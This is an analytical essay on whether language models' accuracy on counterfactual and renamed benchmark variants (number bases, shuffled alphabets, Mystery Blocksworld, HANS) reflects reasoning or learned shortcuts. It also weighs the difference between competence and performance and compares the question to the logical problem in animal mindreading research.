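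For most tasks, the models that did better under the usual conditions also did better under the changed ones. This correlation is a little more informative, but it could also arise because a model trained on more text will have been trained on more examples of both versions. Locating objects in a room was an exception. GPT-4 located them correctly in 98% of rooms by default and in 9% after a rotation of 180 degrees, while Google's PaLM-2 scored 84% and 91%. If a general grasp of coordinates explained success on both versions, GPT-4 should have been the better model on both.

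### Why bases 8 and 16 go better than 9 and 11

With two-digit numbers, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. A model that adapted its usual base-10 method might find 9 and 11 easiest, because they are the closest to ten. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, and Wu and colleagues think the models did better in them because they appear more often in training text.

GPT-4's advantage in base 16 over base 9 disappears as the numbers get longer. It scored 35 points higher in base 16 with two-digit numbers, but 5.5 points lower with four-digit numbers. We would expect this if GPT-4 remembered many short base-16 sums and had no better method for working out long ones than it had in base 9. However, base 16 uses letters as digits, which may cause more trouble in longer sums. In base 8, GPT-4 scored higher than in base 9 at every length.

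The coordinates show the effect of familiarity more clearly. By default, north points to smaller values of *y*, as in most image-processing software, which counts *y* downwards from the top of the picture. Swapping north and south gives the convention of ordinary graphs, so this condition is hardly counterfactual. GPT-4 scored 71% on it, and between 9% and 24% on the other five changed systems, where chance is 16.7%. Nearly all of its accuracy above chance on the changed systems came from one it had probably seen many times.

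The evidence from guitar tunings is weak. Among the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best with "drop-D", a popular alternative, but it got 25.8% of 120 chords right, only two chords more than with the next-best tuning.

A better score in familiar conditions doesn't by itself show that a model lacks an ability. A programmer adds in base 16 better than most people because she has practised, and practice taught her mostly a method. Wu and colleagues accept that one model can both reason and recite. It matters whether earlier exposure gave the model a method or just a stock of answers, but the better score is consistent with either.

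### Exposure and translation

Wu and colleagues warn that their scores may overestimate general ability, partly because the changed conditions may appear in the training data. For instance, people have probably posted code online that draws some of the same objects rotated. If so, the models might do even worse under conditions that are new to them.

A model may also translate a changed task back into the familiar one. In the logic task, Wu and colleagues made true premises false by replacing words. In their hypothetical example, a model has memorised a problem about dogs and is then given the same problem about headphones. It could replace "headphones" with "dogs" and recall the answer. To prevent this in the drawing task, they told the models not to use rotation functions, but they found no good way to forbid translation in the logic task. GPT-4 scored 82.7% on the logic task with false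 premises, its best result on any changed task, and they suggest that translation may be part of the reason.

Translating a changed problem into a familiar form can be a legitimate way to solve it. Someone adding 48 and 36 in base nine can convert them to 44 and 33 in base ten, add these to get 77, and convert back to 85. She has to understand number bases to do this. Translation makes a score misleading only if the model can then answer the familiar version without reasoning, as GPT-4 could on the logic task. Wu and colleagues chose 81 problems for which GPT-4 believed all the original premises and its belief about the conclusion matched the right answer, so it could have got every original problem right by saying what it believed. If it translated a changed problem back, it could use the same shortcut.

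### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute over analogies raises the same problem. In 2023, three psychologists reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could solve many kinds of analogy without examples, about as well as people. In one kind, a string of letters changes into another, and the model must change a third string in the same way. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, then *i j k l* becomes *i j k m*.

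Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that the models were partly reciting training data. They wrote new problems with a shuffled alphabet, in which one stretch runs *k w b f z t* and another runs *q a h v g m*. In one problem, *q a h v* becomes *q a h m*, and the model has to make the same change to *k w b f*. In this alphabet, *m* comes two places after *v* and *t* comes two places after *f*, so the answer is *k w b t*. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on such problems, and Hodel and West concluded that the earlier claims about GPT-3 may not be justified. They also tested people, but only to confirm that the problems were reasonable.

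Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell also found that models did worse with shuffled alphabets than with the normal one. Their follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), varies how unfamiliar the alphabet is by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place or by replacing letters with symbols. It also uses Wu and colleagues' comprehension checks, so that a model that ignores the new alphabet isn't mistaken for one that can't form analogies.

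The psychologists replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024). According to them, the critics hold that the models solve ordinary analogies only because these resemble the training data. They explain the drop differently, saying that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to count places in a list, which language models do badly. On this view, the models can form analogies but fail some problems because they can't count well enough.

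To test this, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 typically used the code to look up each letter's position in the alphabet. For the problem above, it found that positions 12, 13, 14, 15 became 12, 13, 14, 17, stated the rule that the last letter moves two places, and ran more code to apply it. Nobody had told it to use code this way. GPT-4 did much worse than about 200 people without code, but its accuracy with code wasn't significantly different from theirs.

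GPT-4 still got many problems wrong. Based on the error counts that Webb and colleagues report, it solved 40 of 60 problems when the letters moved one place and 30 of 60 when they moved two. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed a different but valid rule, such as swapping two letters by position when the intended rule was to sort them. Lewis and Mitchell had found that 39% of people's errors were of this kind, similar to GPT-4's 46%.

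The two conditions also differed in ways other than code, which may explain some of the gain. Without code, the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, GPT-4 could also write out its reasoning, and the researchers generated new responses when it declined to answer. The best evidence that counting mattered comes from ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It got only one right, and that was the only one where it used code to find the size of the gap.

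Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a new alphabet and got nearly identical results, so recall of published answers is not a good explanation of GPT-4's success. Translation is a better explanation, since the code turns an unfamiliar alphabet into whole numbers, where "add two to the last one" is an easy pattern. The code arguably removed what made the task counterfactual, but GPT-4 worked out for itself that positions were what mattered, and it translated its answer back correctly. That is good evidence that it can find a relation and apply it to new material, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could do the same where no familiar system like the whole numbers fits the problem.

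Even without code, a correct answer to one of these problems doesn't always show that the model used the alphabet. In one of the six types, the model only has to remove a repeated letter.

### Planning with meaningless names

Planning problems offer a longer record, because researchers have tested several generations of models on the same kind of variant. In Blocksworld, a standard example, the task is to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The four possible actions are picking up a block, putting it down, stacking it on another and unstacking it. As *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains, only one block may be held at a time, and a block can't be moved while something is on top of it. A program can check every step of a plan to determine whether it works, and random sequences of actions almost never solve a problem that takes more than a few steps.

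Valmeekam and colleagues introduced a version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which the actions and relations have names unrelated to blocks. "Pick up" might become "qzv", for example. The definitions still state what each action requires and what it changes, so replacing the names in any plan for the original problem gives a plan for the renamed one. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), such versions test whether models use common-sense knowledge to plan, and how much worse they plan without it.

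In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 27 problems with the usual names, 19 with half of the names replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. The problems were otherwise identical, so the usual names must have helped.

The 16 successes (40%) are residual accuracy, but the baseline is above zero. About 12% of the problems in the larger set from which the 40 were drawn start with the goal already achieved. If the 40 are typical, a model that did nothing would solve about five of them. The other problems were mostly short, since half of the larger set can be solved in four actions or fewer.

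Stronger models have faced much harder tests. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems in each of eight planning domains from a 2023 competition. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include elevators, delivery trucks, planetary rovers and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects. The models could not use outside tools and had one attempt at each problem. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each model solved, including results that Corrêa and colleagues added for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

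| System | Usual names | Random names | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 100% |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won one track of the 2023 competition. It had 30 minutes per problem, and names make no difference to it.

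Accuracy after renaming has clearly grown, from zero in GPT-4.1 to 64% of all problems in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of accuracy that models retain after renaming has mostly grown too. The idea that models plan only by using what the names suggest explains all 20 of GPT-4.1's successes, but at most a small part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245.

Some descriptions overstate these results. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) credits the models with valid plans for Blocksworld problems of up to 477 blocks and solutions of up to 1,194 steps. According to the appendix by Corrêa and colleagues, however, 477 is the number of blocks in the largest Blocksworld problem in the test, and 1,194 is the length of the longest plan that another conventional program found for such problems. The models did write some very long plans, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 in the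 elevator domain.

### Ability or practice with renamed problems?

Models could do better on a variant because they have become better at planning, or because their developers trained them on similar problems. Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years, so we can't assume that no recent model was trained on renamed planning problems.

Gemini's written reasoning provides some evidence, because it often names the domain. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four domains behind the random strings: Blocksworld, Sokoban, the truck domain and one about robots painting floor tiles. It can then translate the problem back, as in the example of the dogs and headphones. It never recognised the other four. Its total fell by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If translation explained its success,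 it should have lost much more in the domains it didn't recognise.

This is the best evidence here against translation, but it assumes that the written reasoning shows when a model has recognised something. A model could use a familiar strategy without naming the domain it came from.

If a model had trained on Mystery Blocksworld, the best-known set of renamed problems, renaming should lower its score less in Blocksworld than in other domains. Gemini 3 Pro fits this pattern. It solved 35 Blocksworld problems with the usual names and 39 with random ones, while its total for the other seven domains fell from 198 to 164. But GPT-5 fell from 21 to 12 in Blocksworld, a larger proportional loss than its average, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 to 3. Practice with Mystery Blocksworld is therefore a poor explanation of how these two models still solved some renamed problems.

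It is even less plausible that any of the models remembered particular solutions, because the problems were new and many required long plans in which one illegal step would have counted as failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, which suggests that it had to work out information it could otherwise have got from the usual names.

The growth is therefore evidence that the models can read an unfamiliar description of some actions and put together a long plan that obeys it. It is weaker evidence that they can search for a solution to a new kind of problem. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This well-known method always works, and it needs careful bookkeeping but almost no search. Other domains in the test also have repetitive solutions, and the models did especially well in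 two of them.

Renaming can't distinguish search from the use of learned strategies, because it leaves the structure of each problem unchanged. All eight domains come from a public competition, and a model that had learned how to solve them could use the same strategies under any names. To test for search, researchers would need domains with new rules, for which nobody has published a strategy.

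## Whether the remaining accuracy rests on further shortcuts

A model can still use learned strategies when everything in a planning problem has been renamed. A sceptic can make a similar point about any controlled variant, because its designers disable only the shortcuts they have thought of, and the remaining accuracy may come from shortcuts they missed.

### Language models as approximate retrieval

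In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Subbarao Kambhampati (2024), a computer scientist who works on planning, argues that language models do "universal approximate retrieval" instead of reasoning. Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it often fails to reproduce a long text perfectly and mixes pieces of different texts. On this account, a model can produce a new answer without reasoning.

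He compares testing for reasoning with asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard the question had to think. A good answer now probably shows only that the candidate has practised on old interview questions, and a language model has been trained on far more of them than any person could practise on.

Kambhampati's group tested the account by renaming the actions and objects in planning problems, which makes stored plans harder to find. GPT-4's score collapsed, as the account predicts. But Kambhampati wouldn't necessarily have taken a high score as evidence of planning. He writes that further training on planning problems might well improve a model's guesses, but would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. He wants to know whether a model can do "principled reasoning", and he doesn't count a correct guess unless the system can establish that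 it is correct.

### Why a variant can't remove every cue

There is also a statistical reason to expect missed cues, however language models work. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues define a competency problem as one where no single feature of an item, such as the presence of a particular word, carries any information about the label. If there are two labels, each has a probability of 0.5 given any single word. They think tests of language understanding should meet this condition. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually favourable, but a competent reader knows that the word may follow "not" or be sarcastic.

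People who write test items will tend to violate the condition. Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who drafts items without bias, but throws away a share *r* of the drafts in which a certain word appears with the answer "no". Half of the drafts with the word have the answer "yes", and all of these survive. Of the other half, only a share 1 − *r* survives. Among the finished items that contain the word, the probability of "yes" is therefore

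0.5/(0.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)) = 1/(2 − *r*).

In the original hotel test, 80% of the conclusions with "not" followed from the facts, as we would expect from a writer with *r* = 0.75. A much weaker habit, with *r* = 0.1, gives 52.6%. Among 100 items with "not", this is only half a standard error above 50%, too little to notice. Among 10,000, it is more than five standard errors above. Collecting more items from the same writers therefore makes their habits easier to detect, and also gives a model more examples to learn them from.

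Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, the inference data set, and found that a very large number were significantly associated with a label, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". A model trained on SNLI had learned these associations. Given only a single word as input, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher, on average, when the association was strong than when it was weak.

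A cue that is right 52.6% of the time is nearly useless by itself, but many such cues can be combined into a better predictor. If every item had 25 independent cues of this kind, a majority vote would be right about 60% of the time. With 101 cues, it would be right about 70% of the time. Words in real sentences aren't independent, which would usually lower these figures. Still, a researcher could check a test for revealing words, find none that matters alone, and miss a combination that explains much of a model's score.

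Balancing every word would not solve the problem either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of a training set with four two-word reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but a model can still get all four right by memorising the pairs. It will then misjudge "not very good", because that phrase contains "very good". Niven and Kao worried about the same kind of pattern, where "not" appears in both the claim and the assumption.

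Balancing pairs of features as well can make the task impossible to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example of XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two inputs together determine the answer, though neither predicts it alone. Balancing the pairs would mean adding a copy of each pair with the opposite answer, and a model couldn't learn XOR from the resulting data. In general, if a designer balances every combination of features up to the length of the longest item, a model can learn nothing from the dataset.

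On any test with right answers, some combination of features predicts them, which supports the sceptic. But the existence of such patterns proves very little, because a reasoner uses a predictive combination of features too. To call a pattern a shortcut, the sceptic also has to claim that it would fail on other items.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between tests and models. HellaSWAG, a test about everyday situations, excludes items that an existing model found easy. The first models tested on it scored 47%, but a later one scored 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky see such rises as evidence that larger models find subtler correlations. But scores would also rise if larger models understood more, so we need experiments that show what a model has learned.

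### What BERT learned from 30,000 more examples

McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new items from the same 30 templates as HANS, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT had previously got only 12% of the HANS conflict items right. After retraining, it scored 100%, to the nearest percentage point, on both the entailed and the conflict items for all three heuristics. Its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%.

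BERT could have learned which inferences are valid, or just how to label 30 kinds of sentence pair. Another model, Decomposable Attention, ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the judge saw the actor" from "the actor saw the judge". Yet after the extra training, it got 96% of the entailed items and 100% of the conflict items right for the constituent heuristic. So it must be possible to solve nearly all of these items from the words alone, for example by rejecting the hypothesis whenever the premise contains "unless", "said" or "probably". That rule would fail on "The doctor left, and the tourists said that the lawyer danced", which does entail that the doctor left.

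To see whether the models had merely memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues trained each model five more times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing the model on those six. Averaged over all the templates, BERT got 73% of the entailed items and 56% of the conflict items right when their template was left out of training. That gives an *R* of 0.28, compared with 0.09 after training on MNLI alone and 1.00 with every template included. Only about a fifth of the gain in *R* carried over to templates left out of training.

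The results behind these averages vary widely between constructions. The table gives percentage accuracy on four constructions for which McCoy and colleagues left out both the entailed and the conflict template in the same run. "Before" means training on MNLI alone, and "after" means training on MNLI plus the other templates.

| Construction left out | Entailed before | Conflict before | *R* before | Entailed after | Conflict after | *R* after |
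|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap) | 99 | 18 | 0.17 | 100 | 84 | 0.84 |
| Opening adverbs, such as "certainly" or "probably" | 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 96 | 84 | 0.80 |
| Clauses after verbs, such as "remembered" or "said" | 99 | 22 | 0.21 | 43 | 98 | 0.41 |
| Clauses after "because", "unless" and similar words | 100 | 49 | 0.49 | 3 | 100 | 0.03 |

The adverbs are the best evidence that BERT learned more than templates. "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails that they resigned, but "Probably the lawyers resigned" doesn't. None of the added items began with such an adverb. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on those items stopped BERT from automatically treating a repeated clause as entailed, so that it relied on the adverb's meaning. BERT had presumably learned the difference between "certainly" and "probably" in pretraining.

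The last row shows the opposite. Before the extra training, BERT was fairly good at separating clauses after "unless" from clauses after words like "because". Afterwards, it rejected nearly all inferences from both, including 97% of the valid inferences from the "because" type, which it had previously accepted. Conflict accuracy alone would suggest that BERT had learned to handle "unless" perfectly.

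BERT failed even more clearly on passives. HANS has entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors", and conflict passives, in which the hypothesis keeps the nouns in the same order and so does not follow. In one run, McCoy and colleagues left the entailed passives out of the added training data but kept the conflict ones, and BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. They think BERT may have learned that a passive premise always means non-entailment, because that was true of every passive in the added data.

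On a variant with only conflict passives, a model using this new heuristic would have scored 100%. The heuristic is detectable on HANS only because HANS also includes passives without the conflict. A variant disables a shortcut that models learned from particular training data, and models trained on different data may learn another. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning when the model could have trained on items built like those in the variant. This is a problem for any published test, since developers can include similar items in the training data, intentionally or not.

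The results in the table also come from individual runs of BERT, and McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 runs showed that accuracy on a HANS template can vary a lot between runs. So the exact figures might not be repeatable, but a drop from 100% to 0% is harder to attribute to ordinary variation.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a data set with different vocabulary and with comparisons, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", that don't appear in HANS. Training on all the HANS templates raised BERT's accuracy on the conflict items from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. BERT got all the entailed items right with or without the extra training, so these gains don't come from a greater tendency to predict "not entailed". But the improvement seems mostly limited to sentences about as long as those in HANS.

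### The logical problem in research on animal minds

If BERT gets a missing template right, a sceptic can object that it may have learned a pattern that covers several templates. If it gets comparisons right, the sceptic can say that the pattern may be broader still. A sceptic who never says what the pattern is can repeat this objection after every success, so no result could count against it.

Researchers who study animal minds have argued about a very similar difficulty. A low-ranking chimpanzee might leave food alone when a dominant one is facing it, but take it when a barrier blocks the dominant one's view. She may understand what the other chimpanzee can see, or she may only have learned that dominant chimpanzees go for food when nothing stands between it and their eyes. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) calls these the mindreading and behaviour-reading hypotheses,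 following the philosopher Robert Lurz, and credits Daniel Povinelli, Derek Penn and Jennifer Vonk with the argument known as the *logical problem*.

One animal can't observe another's mind directly, so a mindreader has to infer what others see from cues such as the direction of their eyes. A behaviour reader can use the same cues to predict the same actions. Lurz, quoted in *Nonhuman Mindreading*, holds that every mindreading hypothesis therefore has a complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis. The barrier experiment can't distinguish between the two, and neither can any other experiment in which both make the same prediction.

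One response is to prefer the simpler hypothesis. According to *Snipping or Editing?*, the philosopher Elliott Sober describes behaviour reading and mindreading as causal chains. In both, the low-ranking chimpanzee forms beliefs about what the dominant one is doing. The mindreading chain has one more link, because she also forms beliefs about the dominant chimpanzee's mind before she acts. Behaviour reading is therefore simpler in a single experiment, but over many experiments it may need a separate rule for each, while one concept of seeing could cover them all.

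Lurz looks for experiments in which the mindreading and behaviour-reading hypotheses make different predictions. A review of his book in American Scientist describes one that uses real yellow bananas, fake orange ones and a translucent red barrier that makes yellow bananas look orange. A mindreading chimpanzee familiar with the barrier could expect another chimpanzee to mistake a real banana behind it for a fake. A behaviour-reading chimpanzee that only knew that others go for yellow bananas in their line of sight would expect the other chimpanzee to go for the banana.

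But a critic can add a rule about red barriers to the behaviour-reading hypothesis. *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* argues that Lurz's approach has its own logical problem, and that the two sides disagree about what it takes to represent a mental state.

Halina, in *There is no special problem of mindreading in nonhuman animals*, thinks psychologists can provide evidence of mindreading without first solving the logical problem. She regards the problem as a version of the *theoretician's dilemma*, which arises for any theory that connects observations through something unobserved, because a long enough list of rules connecting the observations directly would fit them just as well. Chemists could replace atoms with such a list, but few people think this undermines the evidence for atoms.

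Halina's reply works well against the claim that some unnamed pattern must explain a model's score. We can always list patterns that give the same answers as reasoning on every item so far, but this is no more of a problem for benchmarks than for science in general. If the list also agreed with reasoning on every future item, it wouldn't be a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define the term. So the claim that a model uses a shortcut implies that the model will fail on some items, and we can ask which ones.

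Researchers can also change what a language model is trained on and check the effect, as McCoy and colleagues did when they removed one kind of passive from BERT's extra training. Researchers can't raise the same chimpanzee again without any experience of barriers.

### What a rival shortcut has to predict

A critic should not have to prove which shortcut a model uses for the objection to be taken seriously. But a shortcut should meet three conditions before it counts as an explanation of the remaining accuracy. The critic should describe it precisely enough for someone else to write a program that uses it. The cue should occur in the benchmark variant, and the model should have had some opportunity to learn it. The shortcut should also predict which items the model solves and which errors it makes, because many different rules can produce the same total score.

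The suggestion that BERT rejected every passive meets these conditions. The rule is easy to program, and it gave the right answer on all of the roughly 1,000 passives added to BERT's training data. It also predicts BERT's 0% accuracy on entailed passives, where guessing would have done far better.

A rule can match the total and still be wrong. On the rewritten hotel test, where the model scored 62%, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 conclusions contain "some" and 160 of these follow from the facts. Another 200 contain "all", and 160 of these don't follow. A program that answers yes to "some", no to "all" and guesses on the other 600 would get

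160 + 160 + 300 = 620

items right, exactly as many as the model. But it would score 80% on the 400 items with a cue and 50% on the rest, so we can check whether the model did too. We have other evidence against it as well. The program ignores "not", so it should do equally well on conflict items and others if the new cues are spread evenly between them. The model's estimated accuracies were 32% and 92%.

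Predictions about single items also need a baseline, because some items are harder than others for almost any method. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 11 small and medium-sized models 1,040 questions about planning problems. The models answered directly, wrote out their reasoning first, or kept notes in files while they searched. Huang and colleagues then used a method from educational testing that gives each model in each condition an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*. The probability of a right answer is

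1/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

A fit based on how good each model is and how hard each question is correctly predicted 84.7% of the held-out right and wrong answers. A shortcut that predicted only 80% of them would be less informative than those two factors.

A version with two abilities fitted better. It multiplies two such probabilities, so strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in the other, and it predicted 86.1% of the held-back answers. One ability mattered most for questions about which actions are possible and what they change, and it improved with larger models and written reasoning. The other mattered most for questions about which situations a plan can ever reach, and it hardly improved. Either ability could still be a collection of shortcuts, but a shortcut explanation would have to account for why the shortcuts help so much more with one kind of question than with the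 other.

Approximate retrieval does well by these standards as an explanation of some models' accuracy. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4, given one solved example, solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems with the usual names and 26 with misleading ones. If GPT-4 could plan and only had trouble with the new names, it should have recovered most of its accuracy when the prompt explained how to translate them back, but it reached only 10%.

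OpenAI's o1-preview did much better. Without a solved example, it solved 587 problems with the usual names, 317 with the misleading ones and 224 with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues had generated the strings for this test in case the published names were in o1's training data. They described earlier models as "approximate retrievers" but o1 as an "approximate reasoner". If they had said that o1 had merely stored more plans, as Kambhampati had said about further training, no result could have refuted their account. They based the new description on both the scores and a guess about how OpenAI had trained the model.

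Some of o1-preview's errors still look like retrieval. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the goals of 100 problems to make them impossible. With the usual names, the model called 27 of them impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. With random strings in place of those names, it wrote a full plan for 79. A system that produces whatever usually follows a planning problem would do this, while one that searched through the possible plans should more often notice that none works. So retrieval may explain part of what o1-preview did, even if it poorly explains the 224 problems the model solved with random strings.

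Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some familiar domains behind the random names, but this does not explain its remaining accuracy, because it lost as many problems in those domains as in the others. The largest loss that Corrêa and colleagues found for it in any one domain, from 25 problems solved to 18, was in the floor-tile domain, which it recognised.

### Problems that nobody has solved

A model that takes the shortcut of recalling an answer from memory shouldn't need any working to produce it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this on 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. They cut off a model's written reasoning at different points and made it answer immediately. With no written reasoning, it was right about 20% of the time in English and several other widely used languages. On harder competition problems, it was rarely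 right when cut off early.

Some of that 20% may not be recall, since a model can do simple sums without writing them down. Liu and colleagues found some memorisation but think it doesn't explain all the early answers. Recall could also account for more than 20%, because writing a few lines might help a model remember a solution.

Problems without a known solution are a stricter test, because there is no answer to recall. Suppose a model tries 50 such problems and solves two. Failing on the other 48 would be little evidence that it can't reason, since mathematicians haven't solved them either. The two solutions would show that it can sometimes produce a solution it hasn't seen, unless someone had already published one that nobody had connected with the problem.

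Solving open problems wouldn't show that the model can do without known methods. Kambhampati expects language models to mix and match what they have read, and an open problem may need only a new combination of two familiar techniques. But most human mathematicians also work by combining known techniques, and we don't usually conclude that they aren't reasoning. The combination has to fit the problem, and each step has to follow from the ones before.

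Kambhampati distinguishes having the knowledge that a plan requires from assembling it into a plan that works, and he counts only the assembling as reasoning. He says a model can sometimes skip the assembling if it has seen a nearly identical case. That is much less likely with an open problem, though a closely related problem may have a published solution.

Kambhampati could still object that the model was guessing. If a system produces thousands of attempts and a person or another program picks out the one that works, much of the credit belongs to the checker. A fixed budget would limit the number of attempts, but the score alone wouldn't show how the model chose between them. In his view, it would matter a great deal whether the model could distinguish its two correct solutions from its failed attempts.

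## Whether errors on the variants understate ability

If some of the right answers on a controlled variant come from shortcuts, the score overstates the model's ability. The score can also understate it, because a variant may require something extra that has little to do with the ability being tested. For example, a model that can plan might lose track of which random string means "pick up". If these extra demands cause many of the errors and shortcuts produce none of the right answers, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

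### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish a system's *competence*, which is what its internal capacities allow it to do, from its *performance*, which is what it does under particular test conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who performs well by cheating, without competence, and a student who knows the material but fails from anxiety. They define a model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't assume that the model knows anything in the human sense.

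They also point out that, when applying the distinction to language models, many researchers warn that a high score may hide a lack of competence, but few warn that a low score may hide competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case of hidden competence. A model that has only learned to continue text may fail a test about someone's false belief because it can't answer in the required format, but may still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one.

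### Three things that can hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf say that a test imposes an *auxiliary task demand* if it requires something that lowers performance but is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. For example, to find out whether a model can tell that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" isn't, we can ask it which sentence is better or compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Comparing probabilities often gives higher scores, because the model doesn't have to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

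*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) reports similar gaps in tests of analogies, reflective reasoning and word prediction. The gaps were largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A variant that adds a task demand can therefore exaggerate the difference in ability between small and large models.

Ignoring irrelevant details, as GSM-NoOp requires, is less clearly an auxiliary demand. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), LLaMA-2-70B-chat attempted mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Its accuracy rose by about 12% when it first extracted the relevant parts and then solved what was left, or by about 10% if the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem. Just telling it to ignore irrelevant sentences didn't consistently help. So on some problems, the model could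 pick out the relevant facts and do the calculation as separate steps, but failed when it had to do both together. Someone measuring only arithmetic can treat the filtering as an auxiliary demand, but deciding which facts matter is a large part of reasoning about real situations.

A model may also fail because the test limits how much computation it can do. If it has to answer immediately, it can't work through many steps in sequence, but writing out its reasoning lets it work through more. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can instead repeat part of its internal computation before answering. In one item, someone puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. On this item, the same model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big when it used few repetitions, and "glow sticks" when it used more.

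The last factor is *mechanistic interference*, where another process in the network disrupts the one that would have produced the right answer. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had developed a general method, but previously memorised answers lowered its score on new sums until further training removed those answers. Similarly, GPT-4 could in principle have a general method for addition and still get base-nine sums wrong because memorised base-ten sums interfered.

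### The robustness argument

Critics of language models often treat failure on a variant as evidence against an ability. This is the robustness strategy that Grzankowski and colleagues examine. It assumes that a model with a capability should do well wherever that capability is enough for the task. If a test adds an auxiliary demand, the capability alone isn't enough, just as the ability to do mathematics isn't enough to solve a mathematics problem written in cipher. Even when the capability is enough, computational limits and interference can make a model fail.

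Grzankowski and colleagues first object that the failure may have another good explanation. Their example is that language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Models process text in tokens, which are chunks of several characters, and may receive this word as "str", "aw" and "berry". Because models have no direct access to the letters, Grzankowski and colleagues think the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor counting.

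They also point out that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say "two", although Noah built the Ark, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. Early and smaller language models often said "two" as well. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's injured son because "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but language models have kept giving this answer when the riddle says that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that people may be less vulnerable to this one, but think that the cause is much the same, in that a familiar question brings up its usual answer too quickly.

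Their other two objections are that critics often leave vague how novel a test must be and how finely to define a capability. A model that has seen a problem in training may solve a copy with new names by recalling it, so a convincing test has to be more novel than that. But it's hard to say how much more, and people also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task. Similarly, we could define arithmetic strictly enough that a single mistake about small kiwis counts against a model, or loosely enough that a pocket calculator has the capability.

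A sceptic can reply that people who say models reason usually mean a general ability that carries over to new problems. If trivial changes make a model fail, it doesn't have this general ability, whatever it might do under ideal conditions. This seems right, and it is a good answer to anyone who claims that a model reasons reliably. But a model can fail often and still have some degree of the ability. The reply also works only if the change is trivial for the ability in question, and a change that a person can handle in two seconds may not be trivial for a model.

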